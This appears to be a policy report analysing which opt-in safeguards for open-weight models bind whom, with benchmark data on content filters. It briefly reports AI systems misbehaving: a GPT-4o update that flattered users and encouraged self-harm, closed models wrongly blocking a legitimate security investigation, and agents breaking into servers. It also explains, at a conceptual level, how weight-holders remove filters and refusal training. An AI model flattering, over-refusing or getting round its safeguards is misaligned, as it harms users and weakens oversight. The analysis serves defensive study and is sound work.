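# What opt-in safeguards for open-weight AI models can and cannot protect against

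## What is an opt-in safeguard, and who decides whether it runs?

An opt-in safeguard is a safety tool, separate from the AI model, that works only if whoever runs the model installs it and keeps it on. One example is a filter that checks what people type into a chatbot and what it answers. Companies that develop AI models often publish such tools with them, but if anyone can download the model, using the tools is optional. The protection they offer therefore depends on who runs the model and what that person wants.

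A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. A large model has billions of them, but they fit in a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger of the company's two open models at 116.8 billion parameters and 60.8 GiB, small enough for a single data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Most developers of such models don't release the training data or training code, although people often call the models "open source".

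The alternative is hosted access. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, and people send requests through an app or an API, a channel that lets other software use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places these arrangements on a scale from models that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to weights that anyone can download. APIs that let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) are near the middle.

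A company that hosts its own model can reverse an update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers then found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI can't do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written. A download site can remove a model, which makes it harder for casual misusers to get, but the copies people already have will keep working.

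The same model can move from one arrangement to the other. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, describes how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights last.

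### One message through a guarded service

Suppose a company runs a chemistry homework app on an open-weight model and has installed one filter to check messages going into the model and another to check its replies. A student asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The company's server first sends the message to the input filter, which is usually a second, smaller machine-learning model used only to classify text against a list of things the company does not allow. If the filter flags the message, the main model never receives it, and the student gets a standard refusal.

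If the message passes, the server adds the company's standing instructions (for example, to answer at school level and stay on chemistry) and sends the whole text to the model. The model answers or declines. Before the student sees the response, an output filter checks it in the same way. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) explains why a service may want both filters. Input filters often target messages that try to trick the model into breaking its rules, while output filters catch a bad answer whatever the question looked like. The paper reports on the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024.

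A flag has no effect until the company decides how the system should respond to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the usual choices: record the event, block or alter the text, alert someone to unusual activity, or shut the system down. The company also sets how suspicious a text must look before the filter flags it. This is difficult because the same words, such as the student's question, could come from a careful cleaner or from someone who wants to make a toxic gas. A stricter setting raises both the detection rate (the share of harmful items that the filter catches) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags). Each filter also takes up memory and delays the answer.

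All of these steps happen in software that the company wrote or installed around the model. Nothing in the weights calls the filters, so a company that leaves out the code that calls them still has a working chatbot.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Some safeguards are built into the weights, so they come with the model wherever it is used. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models have at least two. Before the main stage of training, OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the training text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, so that the models would learn less of it. Later, OpenAI trained them to refuse a wide range of requests. When the model itself refuses a student's request in the homework app, it does so because of this training, and it would refuse even if the company had installed no filter.

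One feature of gpt-oss is partly built in and partly opt-in. OpenAI trained the models to rank instructions by their source, so that the operator's standing instructions override the user's when they conflict. The weights contain this ranking behavior, but the operator has to write the instructions and gets little benefit if they are missing or badly written.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, divides protections for open-weight models into three groups in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Model-based strategies change the model itself, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. Scaffolding-based strategies provide external tools with the model, such as filters, monitors, and watermarks that identify the output as machine-made. Procedural strategies are rules and decisions about the release: giving auditors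 full access beforehand, publishing documentation, releasing in stages, checking who the customers are, or not releasing the weights at all.

Opt-in safeguards belong to the scaffolding group. The Institute describes these as tools that people can "trivially" disable, but says they can still protect against accidental harm, hinder unsophisticated misusers, and give product builders something to start from. Tse and colleagues list the same uses, but they cite the Institute for them, so their list is not an independent finding. The Institute also says its ratings of the techniques are its technical staff's best guesses. The claim that anyone with the weights can disable the tools needs less support, because it follows from the tools being separate from the weights.

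### Who can switch off what

This report distinguishes five roles that people may have when a model is used or causes harm. The developer trains the model and releases its weights. A deployer runs it as a product or service for others. A weight-holder is anyone who runs their own copy and so controls everything around it. A user reaches the model through a deployer's service and does not control its safeguards. A third party does not use the system but may be harmed by it, like a patient whose doctor relies on it. François and colleagues complain that discussions of AI safety focus too much on direct users and too little on third parties. They draw a comparison with car safety standards, which may protect only the driver or pedestrians as well.

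One person or company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. A firm that downloads gpt-oss-120b and builds an app on it is both a deployer and a weight-holder, while a hobbyist who runs the model at home is only a weight-holder. Other firms may also be involved, with one fine-tuning the model and another renting out the servers. If the homework company rents its model from a hosting firm, that firm is the weight-holder, and the two share control over which filters run.

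Control over a safeguard follows from control over the running system, as Casper and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and Tse and colleagues all describe it:

| Safeguard | Who can switch it off under hosted access | Who can switch it off after open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | The company that hosts the model | Any weight-holder, including a deployer, by not running them |
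| Customer checks, monitoring and bans | The company that hosts the model | A deployer, for its own service; a private weight-holder has none to switch off |
| Training to refuse | The developer, by retraining; a customer with fine-tuning access can weaken it | Any weight-holder, by fine-tuning their copy |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Nobody at a stroke; the developer can train it back in | Nobody at a stroke; a weight-holder can train it back in, or supply it while the model runs |

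After release, the developer controls only its own copies of the model. Neither users nor third parties can turn a safeguard on or off, whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Users may still try to trick a safeguard that is running, and nobody asks third parties whether it should run. The difference between hosted and open-weight models is smaller when the host sells fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used it to override the safety training of hosted models too. Even then, the host can keep its filters running and close the customer's account.

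A safeguard binds a person if it constrains them whether or not they agree to it. The homework app's filters bind the student, but not the company that runs the app or anyone else who has downloaded the same model.

### Why OpenAI published a model card

AI companies usually publish a document with each new model that describes how they tested it and what they found. When the model is part of a product, the company can describe the whole system, including the filters and monitoring, and OpenAI calls this document a system card. For gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately chose "model card" instead, because many different people would build and maintain the systems in which the models run and would make their own decisions about keeping them safe.

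OpenAI then advised that in some contexts "developers and enterprises will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections in its own products. (By "developers" OpenAI means those who build applications, whom this report calls deployers.) OpenAI leaves each deployer to judge whether its own context calls for extra safeguards. The document's safety results, in keeping with its name, describe only the models themselves, so a parent or regulator can't use them to find out how safe a particular app is.

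François and colleagues point out that most closed models that companies serve through an API come with some safety mechanisms, including input and output filters. A deployer who switches from such an API to a downloaded model loses these, perhaps without noticing, and has to assemble replacements from a young field in which tools duplicate each other and often do not work together.

Deployers can choose from several replacement safeguards, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, and can use any of them with another company's model. In *Llama Protections*, Meta recommends that deployers check all inputs and outputs against content guidelines they have written for their own use and audience, and warns that no single guardrail suits every case. A filter with rules for an adult fiction site, for example, will block little of what a homework app needs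 to block. The deployer therefore decides both whether a filter runs and what counts as harmful.

### Intended and unintended harm

In the Columbia Convening's account of risk, the intentions of both the system's builder and its user matter. François and colleagues compare a system built to do harm to a weapon, which is likely to hurt people in any setting. A general-purpose system is more like a hammer, which a user may do damage with on purpose or through carelessness. The builder here is whoever puts the running system together. This may be a deployer or some other weight-holder, and is only sometimes the developer. A weight-holder can therefore take a general-purpose system that a developer has released and turn it into one built to do harm.

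In this account, intentional harm involves ill will from builders or users, while unintentional harm arises when people build a tool without bad intent or unknowingly misuse it. François and colleagues single out one kind of unintentional harm, inappropriate deployment, in which someone deploys an immature system or people misunderstand what it can do, and the builder and user share responsibility. They mention the speech-to-text tools that hospitals have adopted to write up consultations. Researchers found that these tools inserted things nobody had said into patients' records, including violent language and imaginary treatments. The deployer and the doctor both meant well, and the person at risk was the patient, a third party. A filter for violent language might have caught some of these passages, but it would have missed an imaginary treatment, because treatments are ordinary in medical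 records. To catch that, the hospital would have needed a different tool that checks the text against its source.

Accidental harm is harm that the deployer did not intend and would have prevented if able. Deliberate misuse is use of a model by someone who intends harm. The two overlap when a malicious user misuses an honest deployer's service. If that service is guarded, the user may switch to an unguarded copy of the same or a similar model, a move called displacement. How much displacement matters depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available to them.

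François and colleagues add that a user's intent is hard to discern and may change, so they also consider ability. They limit their work on safety tools to unintentional harm and intentional misuse by users of low capability. They defend this choice by arguing that debate about open models focuses on malicious actors and neglects casual abuse, inappropriate deployment and the mistakes of well-meaning developers, which they believe account for many of the most pressing risks today. That may well be right, but the study they cite found that tests of AI systems cover ethical and social risks poorly, and it did not count harms by cause. Several of the participants also work for companies that release open models, and have an interest in the outcome of that debate. The scope does not depend on the claim, because it covers the people whom a deployer's filters can reach.

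## Why can it not bind someone who holds the weights?

The argument that an opt-in safeguard cannot stop a weight-holder who intends harm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An opt-in safeguard is separate from the model, and the model works without it.
2. A weight-holder decides which software runs around their own copy of the model.
3. Someone who wants the model's help with a harmful act does better without software that blocks that help.
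4. A weight-holder who intends harm will therefore leave the safeguard out, and it will place no limit on them.

Improving a safeguard does not help it bind someone who holds the weights. A student who wants a homework app to explain how to make a toxic gas has to find wording that the app's filter misses, and a better filter makes that harder. But it doesn't hinder a weight-holder with the same aim, because their messages never go through a filter.

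An opt-in safeguard is by definition separate from the model. If a developer managed to build a model that would not run without its filter, the filter would no longer be opt-in. Someone who holds the weights also, almost by definition, controls the software that runs them, and so can leave the filter out. A licence may require them to install it, and that binds them if someone can find them and enforce the licence, but it does not make the filter any harder to leave out.

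The weakest premise is the one about motive, that a misuser wants to avoid being blocked and will make whatever effort that takes. This may not be true of a careless or impulsive person, which is the starting point for the main objection to the argument.

### Who accepts the argument

Casper and colleagues accept this limit in their account of why open-weight models are hard to manage. They call filters and similar tools very valuable to release with a model, but add that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. A footnote therefore limits their paper to safeguards with "distinct implications" for open-weight models, meaning those that apply to open-weight releases and are not trivial to disable. Output filters fail this test, so none of the paper's 16 open research problems is about content-moderation tools, though they say the strategies they leave out may still be crucial.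 François and colleagues chose almost the opposite scope, limiting their work to unintentional harm and misusers of low capability. The difference in scope roughly follows whether a filter can constrain the person using the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists four kinds of safeguard for models that "benign actors" host: training the model to be safe, monitoring the system as it runs, giving vetted people more access than others, and repairing faults quickly. In the Institute's view, once the weights are public, the last three become "largely infeasible" and the training becomes much harder to rely on.

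That is too strong if it refers to every use of an open-weight model. The company behind the homework app is a benign actor in the Institute's sense, and it can monitor messages, close accounts and fix faults as well as any other host. But nobody can impose these measures on a person who runs a private copy.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that people can trivially disable external safeguards in open-weight models. These statements are not independent. Four of Casper's co-authors work at the Institute, for instance, and several contributors to his paper also worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The overlap matters little here because anyone who runs a model can check the claim.

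Companies with a commercial interest in open models accept this too. In joint guidance for organisations that run such models, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that safeguards run by a provider "are no longer universally enforceable" when other organisations hold the weights (reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

### What a safeguard needs to withstand an attacker

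Computer security has a long-standing account of what a control needs to stop someone who is trying to get past it. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its defences were good at keeping outsiders away from the machine but little use against a legitimate user who wrote programs to reach files above their clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's finding that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment, in which any violation would be an accident. As a result, "the controls that do exist are there to contain accidents or errors".

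The panel proposed a mechanism called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, where each cell contains the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. The panel set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

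- It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can change it can make it approve anything.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these conditions to a computer of the time, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read from or write to a device, the operating system did this for it, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000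 instructions, far too many to test completely. Test teams had also broken into it several times.

A content filter can be judged in the same way. The result depends on whether the person it should stop is a user of somebody else's service or a weight-holder:

| Anderson's condition | Filter in a deployer's service, against a user | Filter published with a model, against a weight-holder |
|---|---|---|
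| Always invoked | Met, if the deployer's code sends every message through it | Not met, because nothing in the weights calls it |
| Tamper-proof | Met, if the user cannot reach the filter's files or settings | Not met, because the weight-holder can change or delete them |
| Small enough to test completely | Not met, because the filter is usually a machine-learning model itself | Not met, for the same reason |

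Even in a well-run service, a filter falls short of Anderson's standard, because a user who can't alter the filter may still find a message that it misclassifies, and nobody can test every possible message in advance. Against someone who holds the weights, the filter meets none of Anderson's conditions.

The comparison also shows why a better filter would not bind someone who holds the weights. Anderson wrote that the reference monitor design assumed, among other things, physical protection of the machine and reliable identification of every user. The Air Force owned the computer, and the secret files stayed on it. A developer that publishes weights gives away what a monitor would guard. Even if nobody could alter the filter, a weight-holder could run the model on a machine without it.

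A more recent parallel comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. MITRE's *CWE-602* describes a server that relies on software on the customer's machine (the client) to carry out a check that should protect the server. In one example, the client asks for a password and sends a request to change an address only if the password is right. The server then changes the address without checking the password itself. An attacker can edit the client so that it skips the password check and sends the request anyway. MITRE also cites a 2022 study of equipment from ten makers of industrial control systems, several of which let the client decide whether a person had logged in correctly.

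MITRE's main remedy is to repeat every client-side check on the server. If the homework company had put its filter in the part of the app that runs on students' phones, it could fix this by moving the filter to its own server, where students can't edit it. The model's developer can't protect the published weights this way, because a weight-holder's copy never contacts a server that the developer controls.

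MITRE adds that client-side checks are still useful. They show honest users what kind of input the system expects and catch accidental errors early. They can also reveal an attack, because input that the client should have rejected is suspicious if it reaches the server. Opt-in safeguards also help honest users, but they can't alert the developer to an attack, because the developer has no server monitoring what happens on a private machine.

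### What adoption does to a good filter

A simple formula relates the quality of a filter to the number of people who use it:

share of harm prevented = share of weight-holders who install the filter × detection rate

For illustration, suppose 60% of weight-holders install a filter that catches 90% of harmful items. The filter then prevents 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the harm. If none of them install it, it prevents nothing, even with a detection rate of 100%.

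The share of harm prevented can never exceed the share of deployers who install the filter, so improving an already good filter may achieve less than getting more people to use it. If 60% of deployers use the filter, raising its detection rate from 90% to 99% increases the harm prevented from 54% to about 59%. Raising adoption to 80% instead increases it to 72%. A stricter setting may also lead some deployers to remove the filter because it causes more false alarms. If detection rose to 95% but adoption fell to 50%, the filter would prevent 47.5% of the harm, less than the original 54%.

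The formula assumes that all weight-holders account for equal amounts of harm and that blocking a request prevents the harm. Both assumptions are probably false. People who intend harm are the least likely to install a filter, and each may cause far more harm than a typical deployer. Suppose 95% of weight-holders install the filter, but the remaining 5% account for half of all the harm. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, because the filter reaches only half of the harm. The estimate should use the share of harm that filters reach, which counts of downloads or installations don't measure.

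It is therefore better to apply the formula separately to each kind of harm. Many well-meaning deployers could adopt the filter, and improving it would prevent more of the harm caused by their mistakes. But almost none of the people who hold the weights and intend to misuse the model will choose to adopt it, so improving the filter barely reduces the harm they cause.

### Would a default stop the casual misuser?

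"Close to zero" is open to dispute. Many people who misuse technology are neither skilled nor persistent, and they may accept whatever settings they find. The UK AI Security Institute itself lists protection against "unsophisticated actors" among the uses of external safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also concedes that many users are likely to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, though it is more concerned about highly motivated users.

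How far this weakens the argument depends on what "unsophisticated" means, which the Institute does not define. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes possible misusers more exactly, by their technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money, and the time they are prepared to spend. Each of these six attributes has four or five levels. On the technical scale, a "Basic" misuser can only write prompts in an existing interface, an "Intermediate" one can run a model on their own equipment, an "Advanced" one can build larger systems around it, an "Expert" can change its weights, and a "Pioneer", the highest level, extends what the field thinks possible. On the time scale, an "Impulsive" misuser acts within 24 hours, while an "Enduring" one keeps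 going for more than six months.

These levels separate two kinds of skill that the objection tends to treat as one. Changing the weights so that a model stops refusing takes Expert skill on Zhang's scale. Leaving out an opt-in filter takes no skill beyond what a person needs to run the model, because the filter is absent unless someone installs it. Bengio and colleagues were writing about safeguards in general, including refusals, and their point about skill applies much better to refusals than to filters.

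The default also favours the misuser for a bare download, because someone who only takes the weights has no filter, while a careful deployer has to do extra work to have one. The objection is more convincing where a Basic misuser meets a filter that someone else has already switched on. This usually happens in a deployer's service, where the misuser is a user and the filter does bind them. It can also happen on the misuser's own computer, if they use a packaged program that comes with a filter running. An Impulsive misuser may then give up at the first refusal, even though they could remove the filter.

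Nobody knows how many misusers are like this. Zhang derived the levels from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and from some other data where that research was thin, but did not count how many real people belong to each. Zhang also surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that some described a possible attacker in detail, while others used labels such as "low skilled" without explaining them. Some major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely not published descriptions of possible attackers. Without such descriptions, it is hard to check a claim that defaults will deter unsophisticated people.

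A low score on one attribute also doesn't make a person harmless. Zhang gives the example of a small extremist cell with little money or equipment but good knowledge of its chosen field and plenty of time. Such a group could be dangerous even if it were clumsy with software. Members who can't remove a safeguard themselves may find someone who can, or use a copy of the model from which someone else has already removed it.

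Ready-made models that no longer refuse harmful requests are now widely available, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This lowers the skill misuse requires, because one expert can modify a model for any number of people who could not do it themselves. The remaining deterrent for a casual misuser is the effort of finding such a model and getting it to run.

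So the objection holds for people who act on impulse and use whatever is in front of them. Stopping them has some value, especially for harms that take little time or knowledge, such as an abusive message written in anger. But the filter doesn't bind them as it binds the student in the homework app, because it works only until they bother to remove it. They are also the wrong people to worry about for harms that take months of preparation, such as weapons development.

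### What does not follow from the argument

Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. He is right about weight-holders who want to cause harm, but the safeguards can still be useful to others. The homework company doesn't want to bypass its own filter, and its students can't. Bengio and colleagues report that deployers widely use filters and monitoring, and that these can prevent many kinds of unintentional harm. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance, openness alone does not determine a system's risk, which also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Help Net Security lists the guidance's five categories of risk as cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and the way people interact with AI, and none of these arises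 only from malice. Anderson's panel considered the accidental release of classified information serious, and thought that well-understood techniques could deal with it.

A host can keep a model's safeguards running, but they can still fail, so hosted models aren't necessarily safe either. Bengio and colleagues reviewed developers' own figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts had fallen but was still relatively high. Those models are now old, and current ones may do better.

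More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a related point in a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), they warn that attackers can breach closed models, people can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Some signatories have an interest in the question because they publish open models or sell the hardware that runs them. Anthropic, which did not sign, also has an interest because it sells access to closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly disputed the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

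The letter's warning about breaches also matters because a host's safeguards bind people only while the host keeps the weights secure. If someone steals a closed model's weights, the company's filters no longer apply to that copy. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but noted that some data centres may be unable to resist the most capable attackers.

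A safeguard that users can't switch off may also stop someone with a good reason to proceed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models to help investigate. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. It benefited from the same freedom that lets a misuser leave out a filter.

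Built-in safeguards may not hold either. They come with every copy of a model, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can at best make removing them burdensome. In a November 2025 update on technical safeguards, *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged the techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models to be immature overall, although leaving harmful topics out of the training data looked more robust than other methods.

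Built-in safeguards can also disappear without bad intent. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance warns that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without hurting its performance. Someone may have done this before the homework company downloads its copy, so the company could be relying on refusals that the model no longer makes. The guidance therefore advises organisations to confirm that a file matches the original developer's version before they test how it behaves.

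### Sorting risks by control, intent and substitutes

Whether an opt-in safeguard can help with a particular risk depends on the answers to three questions.

- Who controls the running system? A filter can bind only people who use the model through a system that someone else controls.
- What does the person in control want? The filter runs only if that person chooses to install it and keep it on.
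- Would another copy do? If a misuser can cause the same harm with an unguarded copy of this model or a similar one, a filter on one service may only send them elsewhere.

The question about copies is close to an idea policymakers already use, called "marginal risk." Bengio and colleagues describe it as the extent to which releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that many small additions, each acceptable alone, can build up to a large increase. Marginal risk applies to a developer's decision to release a model, while the question about copies applies to a deployer's decision to install a filter, where the answer can differ from one harm to another within the same service.

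The company controls the homework app and wants to prevent accidents. Unguarded copies of the model exist, but a student who asks out of curiosity which cleaning products make a toxic gas is unlikely to look for one, so the filter can prevent this harm if it recognises the question.

A fraudster who uses the same app to write scam emails also faces a filter that someone else controls. But another copy of the model could write those emails just as well, so the filter may only move the fraud elsewhere. If the fraudster instead wants the app to reveal other students' records, another copy will not help, because only the company's system has access to them. A filter that blocks this attempt prevents the harm, even though the person is malicious and the weights are public.

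The company itself may have a reason to leave the filter out, perhaps because blocked messages drive away paying customers. In that case, the students still can't control the system, and the company, which can, doesn't want the protection. When someone who holds the weights runs a private copy in order to do harm, the person misusing the model also controls the system and can leave the filter out.

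## How well does it protect the users of a deployer who installs it?

The homework company is the most favorable case for an opt-in safeguard because it wants to prevent harm, it has installed the filters, and its students can't switch them off. The students' protection depends on how well the filters tell harmful messages from harmless ones, and on how much of the harm shows up in messages.

Recent tests suggest the best released filters catch most harmful requests in English and Chinese. Some popular filters do much worse, and even a good filter may miss most of what a particular service needs to block.

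### Tests by outsiders

Many published scores come from a filter's makers or from researchers presenting a rival filter, but people with less stake in the results have run two large comparisons.

In *TRACE*, researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco tested 18 released filters (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They took 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese from two public collections. The harmful prompts cover nine kinds of risk, such as extremism and hate speech, and include attempts to trick the model. The harmless ones come from real conversations with chatbots. Four models answered the prompts, two of them with their refusals removed so that the filters had plenty of harmful answers to judge. Three other language models decided by majority vote which texts were unsafe, so the labels may contain mistakes.

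The main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of a filter's flags that are right), which is high only if both are high. On prompts, the scores ran from 40% for Meta's first Llama Guard to 91% for the best filter. Most filters did worse on the models' answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a competing filter, reports similar averages for answers on six public test sets, about 84% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and 81% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

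Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some apps display it. Filters were least accurate on this text. In one of Wu's examples, a model's reasoning described ways to hide mace from airport security, but the model then refused to explain them in its answer. A deployer who shows users the reasoning should therefore filter it too, and should expect the filter to make more mistakes there.

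The second comparison, *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested how 19 filters handle the rules of particular fields, using more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 real policy documents. For each rule, the researchers had language models with few safeguards write messages that break it, then produced harmless counterparts on the same topic. Two of the authors also work for Virtue AI, a security company, but none of the 19 filters is credited to it.

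Education, one of the eight fields, covers cheating, biased content, breaches of student privacy and unsafe online classes. In the table below, the first two columns show F1 scores from Wu and colleagues, and the last two show detection rates from Kang and colleagues.

| Filter | Prompts (F1) | Answers (F1) | Education (detection rate) | Cybersecurity (detection rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B (Meta) | 73% | 66% | 19% | 70% |
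| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 67% | 63% | 23% | 76% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B (Google) | 60% | 58% | 13% | 52% |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | 86% | 70% | 65% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian, 3B (IBM) | not tested | not tested | 84% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B (OpenAI) | 87% | 81% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B (Alibaba) | 88% | 84% | not tested | not tested |

Llama Guard 4 caught about three quarters of the harmful cybersecurity messages but less than a quarter of the harmful messages about education. This is partly because its standard list of 14 categories, which runs from violent crime to election misinformation, does not include cheating. If the homework company installed it without adding its own rules, the filter would not cover cheating, one of the problems most likely in a homework app.

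The filters also flagged some of the harmless counterparts. On social media messages, the 19 filters had an average detection rate of 48% and an average precision of 70%. Half the test messages were harmless, so a filter with both of those scores would wrongly flag about a fifth of the harmless ones. Those messages were designed to resemble the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would cause fewer false alarms.

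Kang and colleagues also conclude that a smaller filter can beat a larger one, but their figures don't clearly support this. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 score than the 8B version (48.5% against 42.3%), apparently because it flagged more messages, which raises F1 when harmful messages are common. In every field, half of the messages were harmful and only about half of the 1B version's flags were correct, so it did no better than flagging at random.

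*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that the same small filter blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries and wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless ones. The 2B version of ShieldGemma also blocked over 98% of the harmful queries and wrongly blocked only 1.3% of the harmless ones, yet in Kang's test it caught none of the harmful messages about finance or law. A deployer who had seen only one of these tests could reasonably have misjudged either filter.

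A filter may also score well because the test prompts were in its training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests this may have happened with Qwen3Guard's 8B version, which was right on 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of newly written ones. The new prompts were also harder, because they hid the harm in context. But IBM's Granite Guardian scored only 6.5 points lower on them, so their difficulty explains only part of Qwen3Guard's drop. Wu and colleagues also drew on public collections, so Qwen3Guard's high scores in the table may overstate how well it handles new prompts.

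### Results in other languages

The protection a filter gives can depend heavily on language. According to Meta's own figures, which NVIDIA reproduces on its page for the filter, Llama Guard 4 had a detection rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 11% when it checked answers in English. Across seven other languages, including French, Hindi and Thai, the rates were 43% and 3%. Because the filter flags both harmful and harmless answers less often in those languages, a deployer working in French or Thai might see few complaints about wrongly blocked messages and not notice how much harmful content gets through.

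Some filters do as well in another widely used language as they do in English. In Wu's test, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 90% on Chinese prompts and 86% on English ones, although the two sets contain different prompts. Languages with less training data are harder for filters. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. The test was based on questions from 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote rules for how a chatbot should handle each question, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules.

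The 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 97% when the rules and the conversation were both in English. This fell to 85% when only the conversation was in an African language, and to 78% when the rules were too. The larger 120B version fell further, from 95% to 52%. Most filters with fixed categories did badly even in English (Llama Guard 3 scored 50%), probably because they can't apply custom rules, though one of them, CultureGuard, scored 87%. Some of the drop may come from the test, because the researchers used Google Translate, and native speakers checked samples in only four of the ten languages. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) doesn't settle this, because its multilingual test measures the model in ordinary chat, which is not what the model is for.

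A filter can judge the same message differently when the deployer's rules are written in another language. Mozilla's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* put 30 questions about seeking asylum, each in English and Farsi, to three chatbots. Three filters then judged every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under an equivalent policy in Farsi. One filter, Glider, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for between 36% and 53% of the answers, depending on the chatbot. A filter based on GPT-5-nano switched between pass and fail in 10% to 21% of cases. The third, FlowJudge, rarely changed its scores, but it gave high scores to nearly everything.

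This was a small test, and the researchers ran two of the filters only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Still, a deployer who translates its rules for a new market should retest the filter with the translation.

### What a filter does with a million messages

Tests usually contain a far higher share of harmful messages than a real service receives. In Wu's test, 57% of the prompts were harmful, while in a homework app the figure might be one in a thousand. A flagged message in the app would therefore be more likely to be a false alarm.

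Suppose students send 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful messages, which is 900, and misses the other 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, which is 9,990. Of the 10,890 messages it flags, 900, or about 8%, are harmful.

Both error rates look low, but there are 999 harmless messages for every harmful one, so even a small share of them outnumbers the real cases. In general:

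share of flags that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of harmful messages, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The same filter would have an F1 score of about 94% on a test where 57% of the messages were harmful, but about 15% on the students' messages. So a deployer can't use a published F1 score to predict how often its own filter will be right.

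The next table changes the assumptions. The last row uses Meta's English figures for Llama Guard 4.

| Harmful share | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Caught | Missed | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
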